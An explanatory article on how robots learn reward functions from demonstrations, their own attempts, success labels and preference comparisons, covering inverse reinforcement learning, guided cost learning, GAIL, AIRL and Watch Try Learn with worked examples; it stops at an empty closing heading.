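# Learning Rewards by Watching and Trying, Compared with Preference Queries

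## Rewards, demonstrations, attempts and preference queries

Reward learning, a field within robotics and machine learning, studies how a robot can infer what a person wants when the person performs a task, judges the robot's attempt at it, or picks the better of two performances. For a robot to optimise its behaviour, someone has to supply a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves the person's purpose. People who do a task well often cannot write one down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver weighs following distance against speed, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but doubted that they could put numbers on those trade-offs.

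### A cup, a vase and three paths

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup across a table to a marked spot, and a vase stands in between. (University of Washington course slides from 2020 describe a similar task, in which an arm learned from demonstrations to hold a cup upright and keep it out of the space above electronic devices.) We consider only three options for the arm. On path A, it goes round the vase and sets the cup down on the spot. On path B, it moves in a straight line, knocks the vase, and still sets the cup down on the spot. On path C, it does not move.

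A person demonstrates the task by guiding the arm along path A, which gives the robot a complete record of one good run, with the arm's position at every instant. If the robot instead tries path B and the person calls the attempt a failure, the robot learns one bit, and it cannot tell from that bit whether the person objected to the vase or the speed. If the robot shows the person both paths and asks which is better, the answer is also one bit, but it is easier to interpret because the reason for the choice must be something that differs between the paths. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) similarly notes that a demonstration gives an action for every state along the way, while a comparison shows only that one whole run is better than another. Demonstrating is more demanding for the person, who must be able to operate the arm.

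### Trajectories, policies and linear rewards

A state describes the world at one moment, which here means the pose of the arm, the cup and the vase. An action is a command to the arm. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. The reward function R assigns a number to every trajectory. Often R is a sum of rewards collected at each step, but Bıyık points out that it need not be, since a person may care about a property of the whole run.

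Most of the theory assumes that R depends on a short list of measurable properties called features. Let Φ(ξ) be the list of feature values for a trajectory and w a list of weights, one per feature. The linear reward is then

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ),

that is, each feature times its weight, added up. For the cup, take three features: whether the cup ends on the spot (1 or 0), how many times the arm hits the vase, and the length of the path in metres. Path A has the values (1, 0, 1), path B has (1, 1, 0.5) and path C has (0, 0, 0). A person with weights (3, −1.5, −1) wants the cup delivered, dislikes collisions and mildly dislikes detours. The rewards come out as 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

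Linearity is less restrictive than it seems. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) recounts that Ng and Russell defended it in 2000 on grounds of computation and noted that any nonlinearity can go into the features themselves. But someone must choose the features well. If nobody lists the tilt of the cup, no setting of w will make the robot keep the cup upright. Neural networks that compute rewards directly from states or images remove this requirement, but they need more data.

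### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Demonstrations can be used to train a policy in two broad ways. Behaviour cloning treats them as labelled examples, each pairing a state with the action the demonstrator took, and trains a policy to reproduce those actions by supervised learning. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good, then trains a policy to earn that reward.

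Cloning is simple and often works. Its typical weakness is covariate shift, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe as a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the robot meets when it acts. A small mistake by a cloned policy puts the arm slightly off the demonstrated path, where the policy has fewer examples to go on and makes a larger mistake. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the robot acts, an expert gives the right action for each state it visited, and the policy is retrained with these examples added to the original data. This corrects the policy, but the robot still has no description of what its actions are meant to achieve.

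Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no basis for choosing a turn at one the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred that the expert favours high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Similarly, if the vase in the cup example moves twenty centimetres to the left, an exact copy of path A may run straight into it, while a planner that uses the unchanged weights (3, −1.5, −1) will find a new way round. Abbeel and Ng call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and add that blindly following an expert's trajectory on a highway would fail because the traffic is different each time. A reward can also transfer to a robot with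 a different body, such as one with a longer arm, which may need different motions to achieve the same thing.

The reward transfers only if the robot has correctly inferred the aspects of it that matter in the new situation, and demonstrations from the old situation may not be enough to determine them.

### Watching, with and without actions

"Learning by watching" covers two different sources of data. In one, a person controls the robot while its sensors record what its joints do. The person may operate the arm remotely (teleoperation), push it by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or work through virtual reality. *SkillWeave* (2026) describes drawbacks of the first two. Remote control by hand tracking has to translate human poses into robot poses, and some poses that are easy for a hand are inaccurate or impossible for the robot. Hand guiding avoids the translation but puts a person in the camera's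 view, so one system replays each guided motion afterwards to obtain clean images.

In the other, the robot has video of a person doing the task with their own hands. Such video is plentiful but contains no robot actions. *ImMimic* (2025) divides the difficulty into a visual gap, because a hand does not look like a gripper, and an action gap, because the two differ in size, joints and dynamics. Hand poses can be estimated from the video and converted into robot motions, but *GHOST* (2026) notes that the estimates are noisy. GHOST therefore takes only intermediate goals from human video and learns detailed control from robot demonstrations. *LUCID* (2026) goes further and uses no teleoperation, taking intent from video and learning control in simulation.

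The missing actions matter less for reward learning than for cloning. Abbeel and Ng define their reward on states alone and assume only that the learner can observe the sequence of states the expert passes through. Video can in principle provide this sequence, if the robot can extract the relevant features from the images. But video does not show the robot how to reach those states with its own body, which is one reason watching and trying are so often combined.

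### What a robot gains by trying

Attempts serve at least three purposes, and methods that all claim to learn from trial and error may be using them for different ones.

The most familiar reason for a robot to make attempts is to find out how the world responds. A reward function may penalise a robot arm for hitting a vase, but it contains no information about which motor commands lead to a hit. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns this by acting, observing the results and adjusting its policy towards higher reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as alternating between adjusting the reward and adjusting the policy to do well on it. Each round of policy adjustment needs experience, on a real robot or in a simulator.

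Attempts can also provide a contrast for the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from a random policy and measures its average feature totals. It then searches for feature weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and adds it to the set. It repeats these steps until the margin is negligible. Geometrically, this separates two sets of points, with the expert's behaviour labelled +1 and the learner's policies labelled −1. No person looks at the attempts, so the −1 label rests on the assumption that the learner is still worse than the expert, which is safe at first but becomes less so as the learner improves.

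A third use of attempts is to have a person judge them, either by marking one as a success or failure or by comparing two. These attempts carry no information about the reward until the person responds. Even a simple verdict needs some interpretation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites evidence that people praise or punish a robot relative to how well they expected it to do.

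### The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry models

To get from behaviour to a reward, the robot needs an assumption about how people act given what they want. Assuming perfect behaviour is too strict, since a single clumsy movement would then rule out the true reward. The common alternative is the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward. For a demonstration this gives

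P(demonstrate ξ | w) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have shown. The scale β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rare.

The three paths for the cup, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The person therefore demonstrates path A with probability 0.67, path B with 0.24 and path C with 0.09. Raising β to 3 increases the probability of path A to 0.95.

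For a comparison only two trajectories compete:

P(choose ξ₁ over ξ₂ | w) = exp(β·R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β·R(ξ₁)) + exp(β·R(ξ₂))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability depends on the two rewards only through their difference. Path A's reward is 1 higher than path B's, so with β = 1 the person chooses A with probability 0.73.

The robot does not know w, so it infers w from the observed behaviour. It uses these formulas to calculate how probable that behaviour would be under each candidate w, then uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the candidates that make the behaviour most probable. The table shows this calculation for four possible people, all with β = 1.

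| What the person cares about | Weights w | R(A), R(B), R(C) | Chance of demonstrating A | Chance of choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, vase, short path | (3, −1.5, −1) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Delivery, short path | (3, 0, −1) | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Vase, short path | (0, −1.5, −1) | −1, −2, 0 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If the robot starts by giving all four rows equal probability, one demonstration of path A raises the first row's probability from 25% to 42%. One answer preferring A to B would instead raise it to 31%. The two kinds of feedback are roughly equally informative about the vase. But comparing A with B cannot distinguish the first row from the third, because both paths deliver the cup, so the answer does not depend on whether the person wants it delivered. Comparing A with C would have addressed that. The robot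 can choose its questions, whereas in Bıyık's account it is passive during a demonstration.

The weak point of both formulas is β. Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann form by assuming that a person settles for a choice whose reward falls short of the best by a fixed amount on average. Real shortfalls are often systematic. Bıyık cites findings that people take consistently risk-averse or risk-seeking actions, and that they want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A robot that treated their driving as noisy evidence of their wishes would converge on the wrong style with high confidence, however many demonstrations it saw. Comparisons have biases too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns preferences over the outputs of AI models, objects to the standard practice of fixing one β for all comparisons and gives less weight to those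 likely to reflect bias.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

The two formulas have the same structure, and Jeon and colleagues generalised this into a framework they call reward-rational choice. It treats every piece of feedback as an approximately reward-maximising choice from a set of options. Applying it requires specifying the set and a "grounding", a rule that turns each option into robot behaviour so that the reward function can score it. For demonstrations and comparisons the grounding is trivial, because the options are already trajectories. They differ only in the set, which contains the two trajectories shown in a comparison and every trajectory the person could have performed in a demonstration.

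Praise and blame can also be treated as choices between trajectories, with more work. Jeon and colleagues interpret praise as choosing what the robot did and blame as choosing what the person had expected it to do. If the person expected path A and the robot took path B, the chance of praise is the Bradley-Terry probability of B against A, or 0.27. A verdict on a single attempt thus becomes a comparison with a trajectory that nobody has shown, which the robot has to guess.

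The account also explains why demonstrations are both more informative and riskier than comparisons. Nobody has to list the possible paths, because the person searches through them and shows the best one. But the robot never sees the set of paths the person chose from and may assume the wrong one. The forum post *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* describes this problem as a mismatch between the choices a person considered and the choices the robot attributes to them. Suppose that a cupboard door blocks path A, and a person who cares about the vase demonstrates path B because it is the only way to deliver the cup. A robot that believes path A was available will find path B 2.4 times as probable from somebody indifferent to the vase (the second row of the table) as from somebody who cares about it (the first). With the correct set, containing only B and C, the ratio falls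 to 1.3. A comparison largely avoids this error because the person and the robot can both see the options.

The Boltzmann formula is also harder to compute for a demonstration than for a comparison, where the denominator has only two exponentials. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the choice set for a demonstration is very large and possibly infinite, which makes the denominator impossible to evaluate directly. Practical methods either work only with small state spaces or linear rewards, or estimate the sum from samples.

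### Reward ambiguity

Reward ambiguity means that many different reward functions fit the same feedback equally well. Even perfect feedback rarely removes it. The simplest example is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every trajectory then scores zero, so any demonstration is optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this ambiguity degeneracy and treats it as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning.

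The Boltzmann model at least partly rules out the zero reward. Someone who cared about nothing would act at random, so the last row of the table gives path A a probability of only one in three, half of what the first row gives it. Other ambiguities remain, because adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes no probability in either formula, and neither does doubling all the weights while halving β. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to an arbitrary function of the state, which shifts rewards along a path without changing which policy is best.

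Algorithms therefore need another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng choose the reward that gives the demonstrations the widest margin over the learner's early attempts. Maximum entropy methods assume as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), like Abbeel and Ng, uses a comparison with worse behavior. It selects the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, which excludes any reward that scores the two alike.

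Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether path A scores 2 or 12. It does harm when it concerns features that never varied while the person was giving feedback. If every demonstration took place on an empty table, the weight on hitting a vase doesn't affect any of the probabilities, so a robot can give it any value and explain the data equally well. Abbeel and Ng can guarantee performance close to the expert's without recovering the true reward, because matching the expert's feature totals is enough in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The guarantee doesn't extend to environments with new features, such as a table with a vase on it.

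## Guided cost learning from demonstrations and the robot's own attempts

The Boltzmann formula for a demonstration's probability contains a sum that is too large to compute directly. Guided cost learning estimates this sum using the robot's own attempts at the task. The method builds on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model how people drive and navigate, using noisy and imperfect recorded data.

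### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The model gives each trajectory ξ the probability

p(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(ξ′)).

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and Z (the partition function) is its denominator. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations, and "maximum entropy" refers to the rule of picking the most spread-out one. For a linear reward, that distribution has the exponential form above.

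The robot looks for the weights w that make its N demonstrations most probable. Taking logarithms and averaging over the demonstrations gives the quantity to maximise:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ w·Φ(ξᵢ) − log Z(w).

To improve w, the robot needs the gradient of L, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The gradient of the first term is simply the average of the demonstrations' features. For the second term, the gradient of log Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z. Each exponential exp(w·Φ(ξ)) in Z contributes Φ(ξ)·exp(w·Φ(ξ)), and dividing by Z turns the exponential into the probability p(ξ). The result is Σ p(ξ)·Φ(ξ), the average features that the model expects under the current weights. So

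gradient = average features of the demonstrations − average features expected under the current reward.

If the demonstrators hit the vase less often than expected under the current reward, the weight on collisions goes down. Learning stops when the average feature totals in the demonstrations match those expected under the current reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee relies on the same match.

The first average is easy to compute, but the second requires Z, which changes whenever the weights change. Early applications calculated Z exactly by dynamic programming, which works only for small, discrete problems with known dynamics. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) worked with a robot arm whose seven joints received new commands 20 times a second for five seconds. Even if each joint had only two possible commands, there would be 2⁷⁰⁰ command sequences, a number with more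 than 200 digits. The motion each sequence would produce is also unknown in advance, since it depends on friction and on the objects the robot touches.

### The guided cost learning loop

A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so guided cost learning is a form of reward learning. It estimates Z by importance sampling, a standard way to estimate a large sum from a few of its terms. The robot makes M attempts and divides each attempt's exponential by q(ξ), the probability that its controller would produce that trajectory:

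Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ).

Dividing by q gives more weight to trajectories that the controller rarely produces, which corrects for the controller's habits.

The estimate is poor if the attempts miss the trajectories with high rewards, because those contribute most to Z. Earlier sampling methods drew all their trajectories from one fixed distribution, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues instead improve the controller as the reward changes, so that the attempts move towards the trajectories that matter. The loop has five steps:

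1. The controller starts out random or as a rough fit to the demonstrations.
2. The robot runs the controller a few times (five times per round in the simulated experiments) and adds the attempts to a pool of all earlier ones.
3. The algorithm updates the reward, using the demonstrations for the first average in the gradient and the weighted pool for the second.
4. The robot improves its controller under the new reward. It fits a simple local model of the dynamics to its latest attempts and limits how far the controller can change, which keeps it from chasing an early and inaccurate reward.
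5. The process repeats from step 2, and ends with both a reward function and a controller.

Many older algorithms trained a policy to completion every time they changed the reward. In guided cost learning, each reward update needs only a small policy improvement, which makes the method practical on a physical robot.

### One update with three trajectories

In the example with the cup, the vase and the three paths, suppose the person has demonstrated path A once. The robot's current weights for delivery, collisions and distance are (1, 0, 0), so only delivery affects the reward. Its controller takes path A 10% of the time, path B 60% and path C 30%, and ten attempts happen to match those proportions.

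| Path | Attempts | Current reward | exp(R)/q for each attempt | Total weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (round the vase) | 1 | 1 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 0.42 |
| B (hits the vase) | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 27.2 | 0.42 |
| C (stays still) | 3 | 0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

The weights add up to 64.4, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 6.44 for Z. This equals the exact sum, e + e + 1, because the attempts covered all three paths in the right proportions.

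Weighting the attempts by the shares in the last column gives expected features of 0.84 deliveries, 0.42 collisions and 0.63 metres. The demonstration has 1 delivery, no collisions and 1 metre. The gradient is the demonstration's features minus the expected features, (0.16, −0.42, 0.37), and a step of size one changes the weights to (1.16, −0.42, 0.37). The model's probability for path A rises from 0.42 to 0.57. An unweighted average of the attempts would have given 0.6 collisions, and the robot would have penalised collisions more heavily just because its controller was prone to them.

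The weight on length has moved in the wrong direction. The person mildly dislikes detours, but the only demonstration was longer than the average alternative, so the update rewards length. Demonstrations on an empty table, where the person moves straight to the spot, would bring this weight back down.

The example also shows why coverage matters. If the controller had never taken path A, the estimate of Z would have been only about 3.72. Worse, the estimate would no longer grow with the reward for path A, so the updates could keep raising that reward without limit. Finn and colleagues found that this often happened when they used small batches of trajectories, and they prevented it by adding the demonstrations to the pool of attempts.

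### Placing a dish and pouring almonds

Finn and colleagues used a neural network for the reward instead of hand-picked features. The gradient keeps its form, except that the derivative of the network's output with respect to its parameters replaces Φ. Because such a network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, they added two penalties. One discourages rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory. The other encourages rewards to rise steadily during a demonstration, and it suits tasks that end in a goal state. Without the first penalty, a simulated arm failed to insert a peg into a hole.

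They then tested the method on a PR2 research robot. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. When the researchers wrote a cost function by hand, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. In the other task, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, and it could locate the second cup only through its camera. People demonstrated both tasks by guiding the arm by hand. The paper's appendix lists 20 demonstrations for the dish task and 30 for pouring, while the main text gives 25 to 30 for both.

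The baseline was relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which also estimates Z from samples but keeps the sampling distribution fixed. In the table's success rates, a dish trial counts as a success if the plate ends up unbroken in the correct slot. The pouring rate is the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy baseline | Guided cost learning, controller from the loop | Guided cost learning, new controller trained on the finished reward |
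|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Guided cost learning used 90 attempts for the dish, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions. The baseline used 100 samples for the dish and 150 for each cup position, so its failures were not due to a lack of data. In simulation, more samples generally did not help the older methods, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. The affine reward, roughly a quadratic penalty on distance from a fixed target state, was too simple to describe pouring.

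The last column tests whether the finished reward can train a new controller for a new position without further reward learning. This worked for the dish, but in the pouring task the new controller moved only 34% of the almonds. It did far better when the robot kept updating its reward while practising at the new position. Finn and colleagues suggest that attempts at the new position reveal which factors separate success from failure, and they note that on hard tasks one can keep the controller and discard the reward. Discarding the reward gives up much of the appeal of inferring one, since the pouring reward did not carry over reliably even to another position of the cup.

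### Telling demonstrations from attempts with a classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a robot should learn a reward at all if the aim is to imitate. They proved that unrestricted maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, followed by training on the resulting reward, produces a policy that takes each action in each state as often as the expert does. Their method, GAIL, aims for that match directly. A classifier learns to tell whether an individual state-action pair came from the demonstrations or from the learner's attempts, and the policy earns more reward for pairs that the classifier mistakes for demonstrations. The classifier and the policy take turns improving, as in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network learns to produce images that another cannot tell from real ones.

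Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the humanoid task it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning did better on one simple reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but many attempts, about as many as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. That many attempts is acceptable in a simulator but harder to carry out on a physical arm.

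When GAIL succeeds, the classifier can no longer separate the two sources and outputs 0.5 for everything. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, such a classifier is useless as a reward. Their method, AIRL, builds on earlier theoretical work that had rewritten guided cost learning as a classification problem. AIRL gives the classifier a particular form:

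D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)],

where D is the estimated probability that action a in state s came from a demonstration, and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes that action. The robot already knows π, so the classifier can improve only by adjusting f. When the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but f now equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities and still contains information about what the expert prefers.

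That information mixes the goal with the surroundings. If a wall blocks the right side of a maze, f rewards turning left, and it will continue to do so after someone moves the wall. The cause is an ambiguity in the reward called shaping. Shaping adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, where h is any function of the state, s and s′ are the current and next states, and γ is a discount on later rewards. This shifts rewards along a path without changing the best policy, but the original and shaped rewards can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change.

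AIRL deals with this by splitting f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The h terms can absorb the shaping, and g, which depends only on the state, is the reward the robot takes to new environments. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, its states meet a mild condition on how they connect, and the true reward also depends only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result with the same assumption about the reward. The result would not cover a case where a person cares how hard the arm pushes as well as where the cup ends up.

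Fu and colleagues tested transfer by changing the environment between learning the reward and using it. In a maze whose wall moved to the other side, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. They also trained a reward on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl with the hind legs and scored 130, less than half the 316 achieved by training on the true reward. A policy copied over from GAIL did not move forward and scored −59. Restricting g to states lowered the score on a simulated running task, where no transfer was needed, from 1,840 to 892.

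Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, all these methods contrast demonstrations with the robot's attempts, however good those attempts are. If the robot happens to take path A, the same behaviour is labelled once as a demonstration and once as an attempt, and the two labels cancel. But if it finds an undemonstrated route round the other side of the vase, a flexible classifier learns to recognise that route as an attempt, and the route's reward falls even if it is as good as or better than any the person showed. In guided cost learning the effect comes through Z, which grows with the reward of every trajectory in the pool. Making the demonstrations more probable therefore means lowering the reward of good alternatives too, which keeps even a competent learner tied to the demonstrator's habits.

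### Learning a reward from five demonstrations and then practising

Some recent methods learn the reward first and keep it fixed while the robot practises. FLORA, the system described in *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), learns its reward from five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects in three dimensions and expresses their positions relative to the objects, which removes most of the effect of colour, background and camera angle. A large language model then writes short programs that turn these positions into a measure of progress. A numerical search tunes the constants in each program, and the language model revises the best programs. FLORA ranks programs higher if their progress measure rises during a demonstration and identifies the correct stage of the task.

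During practice, the robot receives a yes-or-no success signal from a classifier, FLORA's progress measure as γφ(s′) − φ(s), and similar bonuses for passing milestones. AIRL is designed to remove this kind of shaping term, but Xu and colleagues add it because it gives the robot feedback at every step and is guaranteed not to change which policy is best. That guarantee covers only the shaping, so a robot that can fool the success classifier still has an incentive to do so.

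They compared FLORA with the success signal alone and with ReWiND, a neural network that estimates progress from video. A Franka arm practised three tasks, starting from 5 demonstrations for the first two and 20 for the third. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials after 20, 40 and 60 minutes of training.

| Task | Success signal alone | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a box | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
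| Inserting a peg | 0, 0, 8 | 5, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 9 |

The box-opening reward also worked in new conditions without retraining. After 30 minutes of practice in each, the arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the box shifted by 10 centimetres in each direction, 15 with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 with two unfamiliar boxes. ReWiND succeeded in at most 2 in any of these four conditions. FLORA transferred much better here than guided cost learning did with pouring, although the tasks differ and FLORA had the help of a success signal.

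A reward learned only from successes can be poor at telling good runs from bad ones. In one simulated test, Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a neural network that received the same tracked points and had never seen a failure. The network followed progress in successful runs almost perfectly, but its correlation for ranking good runs above bad ones was 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the program. Guided cost learning gets its bad examples from the robot's attempts, whereas FLORA relies on the rigid form of a short program to rule out rewards that would score failures highly. FLORA still needs varied demonstrations. In one simulated task, its ranking correlation at new positions dropped from 0.92 to 0.17 when the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the possible positions. FLORA also assumes that progress never has to reverse, so it penalises a robot for pulling back a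 jammed peg to try again.

*TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing failures to the training data and uses touch instead of vision. Sensors on a gripper's two fingers record how their surfaces deform, and a neural network learns to estimate from this how much of the task is complete. Its target rises from 0 to 1 during a successful run, falls when the training process plays part of that run backwards, and stays at 0 throughout a failed run. Unlike GAIL's classifier, the network does not score an attempt low merely because the robot made it. But someone or something has to label the failed runs, and the target in a failed run is 0 even during a firm grasp that came before the mistake.

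In simulation, Wu and colleagues trained the network for each task on 200 successful and 800 failed runs by partly trained robot policies rather than people, all with the object in one position. New policies then practised with objects in other positions, using the tactile reward alongside a hand-written reward for basic steps such as reaching and lifting. On nut threading, success rose from 34% to 56%. Touch also transferred better than vision: even after training on several positions, ReWiND's average gap between successful and failed runs shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 when the objects moved to new ones, while the tactile reward still separated the two clearly.

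The gains were larger on a physical robot, but there the policy learned from a fixed set of recorded runs and made no attempts of its own. People operated the robot remotely to record 40 successful and 40 failed runs for training the reward, and another 90 of each for training the policy. Adding the tactile reward to human success labels raised the success rate from 37% to 97% for picking up a cube, by 45 percentage points for picking up a peg, and by 10 points for inserting it.

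FLORA's success signal and TaRL's failed runs both depend on some judgement of whether an attempt worked. Guided cost learning, GAIL and AIRL have no such judgement, and learn from attempts only what else the robot could have done. In the cup example, ten attempts were enough to calculate Z exactly. With a thousand more, the weight on length would still move in the same wrong direction, because the robot would still have only one demonstration to infer whether the person likes detours.

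## Watch, Try, Learn with one demonstration and one attempt

A robot can learn a lot from a yes-or-no label on a single attempt if it has already narrowed the task down to a few possibilities. *Watch, Try, Learn* (Zhou, Jang and colleagues, 2019), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020, introduces a method for this situation. The robot watches one demonstration, makes one attempt, receives a success label and tries again.

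### What one demonstration leaves open

One demonstration can leave the task unclear, because several tasks may fit what the person did. Even when the goal is clear, the demonstration may not show how to reach it in a new scene. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of where to grasp an object that has moved, and how hard to push one so that it slides without falling over. More demonstrations could help with both problems, but they take effort, and the demonstrator may not know which part is giving the robot trouble. An attempt by the robot shows the difficulty directly and is easy to judge.

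A single label cannot teach a robot to push objects from scratch. The method therefore relies on meta-learning, which means training on many related tasks so that a new one takes very little data. Each training example is a small learning problem, such as a demonstration of an unfamiliar task followed by the same task in a rearranged scene. After hundreds of these problems, the network has learned what the tasks have in common, such as how to grip a cup, and which differences between them matter. The final test uses new tasks of the same general kind.

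### Training the two policies

The method uses two neural-network policies, one for the attempt and one for the retry. The first, π₁, chooses an action a from the current state s and the demonstration d. Each training task comes with at least two demonstrations. The network receives one of them as d and has to predict the demonstrator's actions in the other, d′. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

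L₁(θ) = average of −log π₁(a | s, d) over the state-action pairs (s, a) in d′,

where θ stands for the network's weights, and the average also runs over tasks and pairs of demonstrations. The loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. This is behaviour cloning with a demonstration as an extra input, an approach known as meta-imitation learning.

Zhou and colleagues then freeze π₁, let it attempt the training tasks, and store each attempt τ with its success label. The second policy, π₂, has weights φ and trains on

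L₂(φ) = average of −log π₂(a | s, d, τ) over the state-action pairs (s, a) in d′.

The only new term is τ. In the gripper experiments described below, part of π₂ condenses the label, 40 moments from the demonstration and 40 from the attempt into a short list of numbers. The policy takes this list and the current state as input at every step. Its weights don't change on a new task, so everything the robot learns from its attempt has to fit into the list.

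Using a single policy for both the first attempt and the retry would be simpler, but every update that improved the retry would also change how the policy made its first attempt, so the stored attempts would no longer resemble its current ones. Earlier methods collected new attempts after every update, which can add up to hundreds of thousands. Because π₁ is frozen, the stored attempts stay representative and one round of collection is enough. In the camera-based experiments, that round came to 1,500 attempts.

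The loss discourages π₂ from simply repeating an attempt labeled a success, because it scores π₂ on a different run, d′, in which the objects start elsewhere. The exact motions that worked in τ would mostly miss them, so π₂ does better by inferring what made the attempt succeed. Failed attempts also help, because they can rule out an interpretation of the demonstration.

### Pushing the cup or the left-hand object

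One family of tasks in the simulation involves pushing one object into another. Suppose a cup stands on the left of the table and a teapot on the right, and the person pushes the cup into the teapot. This demonstration fits both "push the left object into the right one" and "push the cup into the teapot" equally well. The two objects then swap sides before the robot's turn. If the first task is the intended one, the robot should now push the teapot, but if the second is, it should push the cup from right to left. Without the swap, both tasks would call for the same motion.

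The loss L₁ determines what the first policy does when a demonstration has two equally likely readings. If the cup is the right object in half of the training tasks that fit the demonstration, L₁ is lowest when the policy goes for the cup half the time. Zhou and colleagues describe this strategy as posterior sampling, in which the robot acts on its current belief about the task. Likewise, L₂ is lowest when the second policy's choices match the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the attempt. Neither network explicitly calculates these beliefs, but a perfectly trained one would act as if it did.

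Suppose the robot pushes the cup into the teapot and the label is "failure". If the robot always executed its pushes cleanly, the label would settle the matter, and the task would have to be "left into right". But a robot that has chosen the right object may still fumble the push. Let e be the probability of that. A failure is then certain if the task is "left into right" and has probability e if the task is "cup into teapot". Starting from 50%, the belief in "left into right" becomes

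0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5·e) = 1 / (1 + e).

The belief rises to 83% with e = 0.2 but only to 67% with e = 0.5, because a bad push could easily have caused the failure. A success would rule out "left into right" for any value of e, because pushing the cup cannot succeed at that task.

This calculation uses only the label, but π₂ also receives the attempt. If the cup clearly reached the teapot and the label is still "failure", the robot has pushed the wrong object. If the gripper never touched the cup, the attempt would have failed under either reading, so the belief should stay at 50%. A robot that cannot tell these cases apart will sometimes abandon the right object just because the gripper missed it.

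### A success label compared with a preference query

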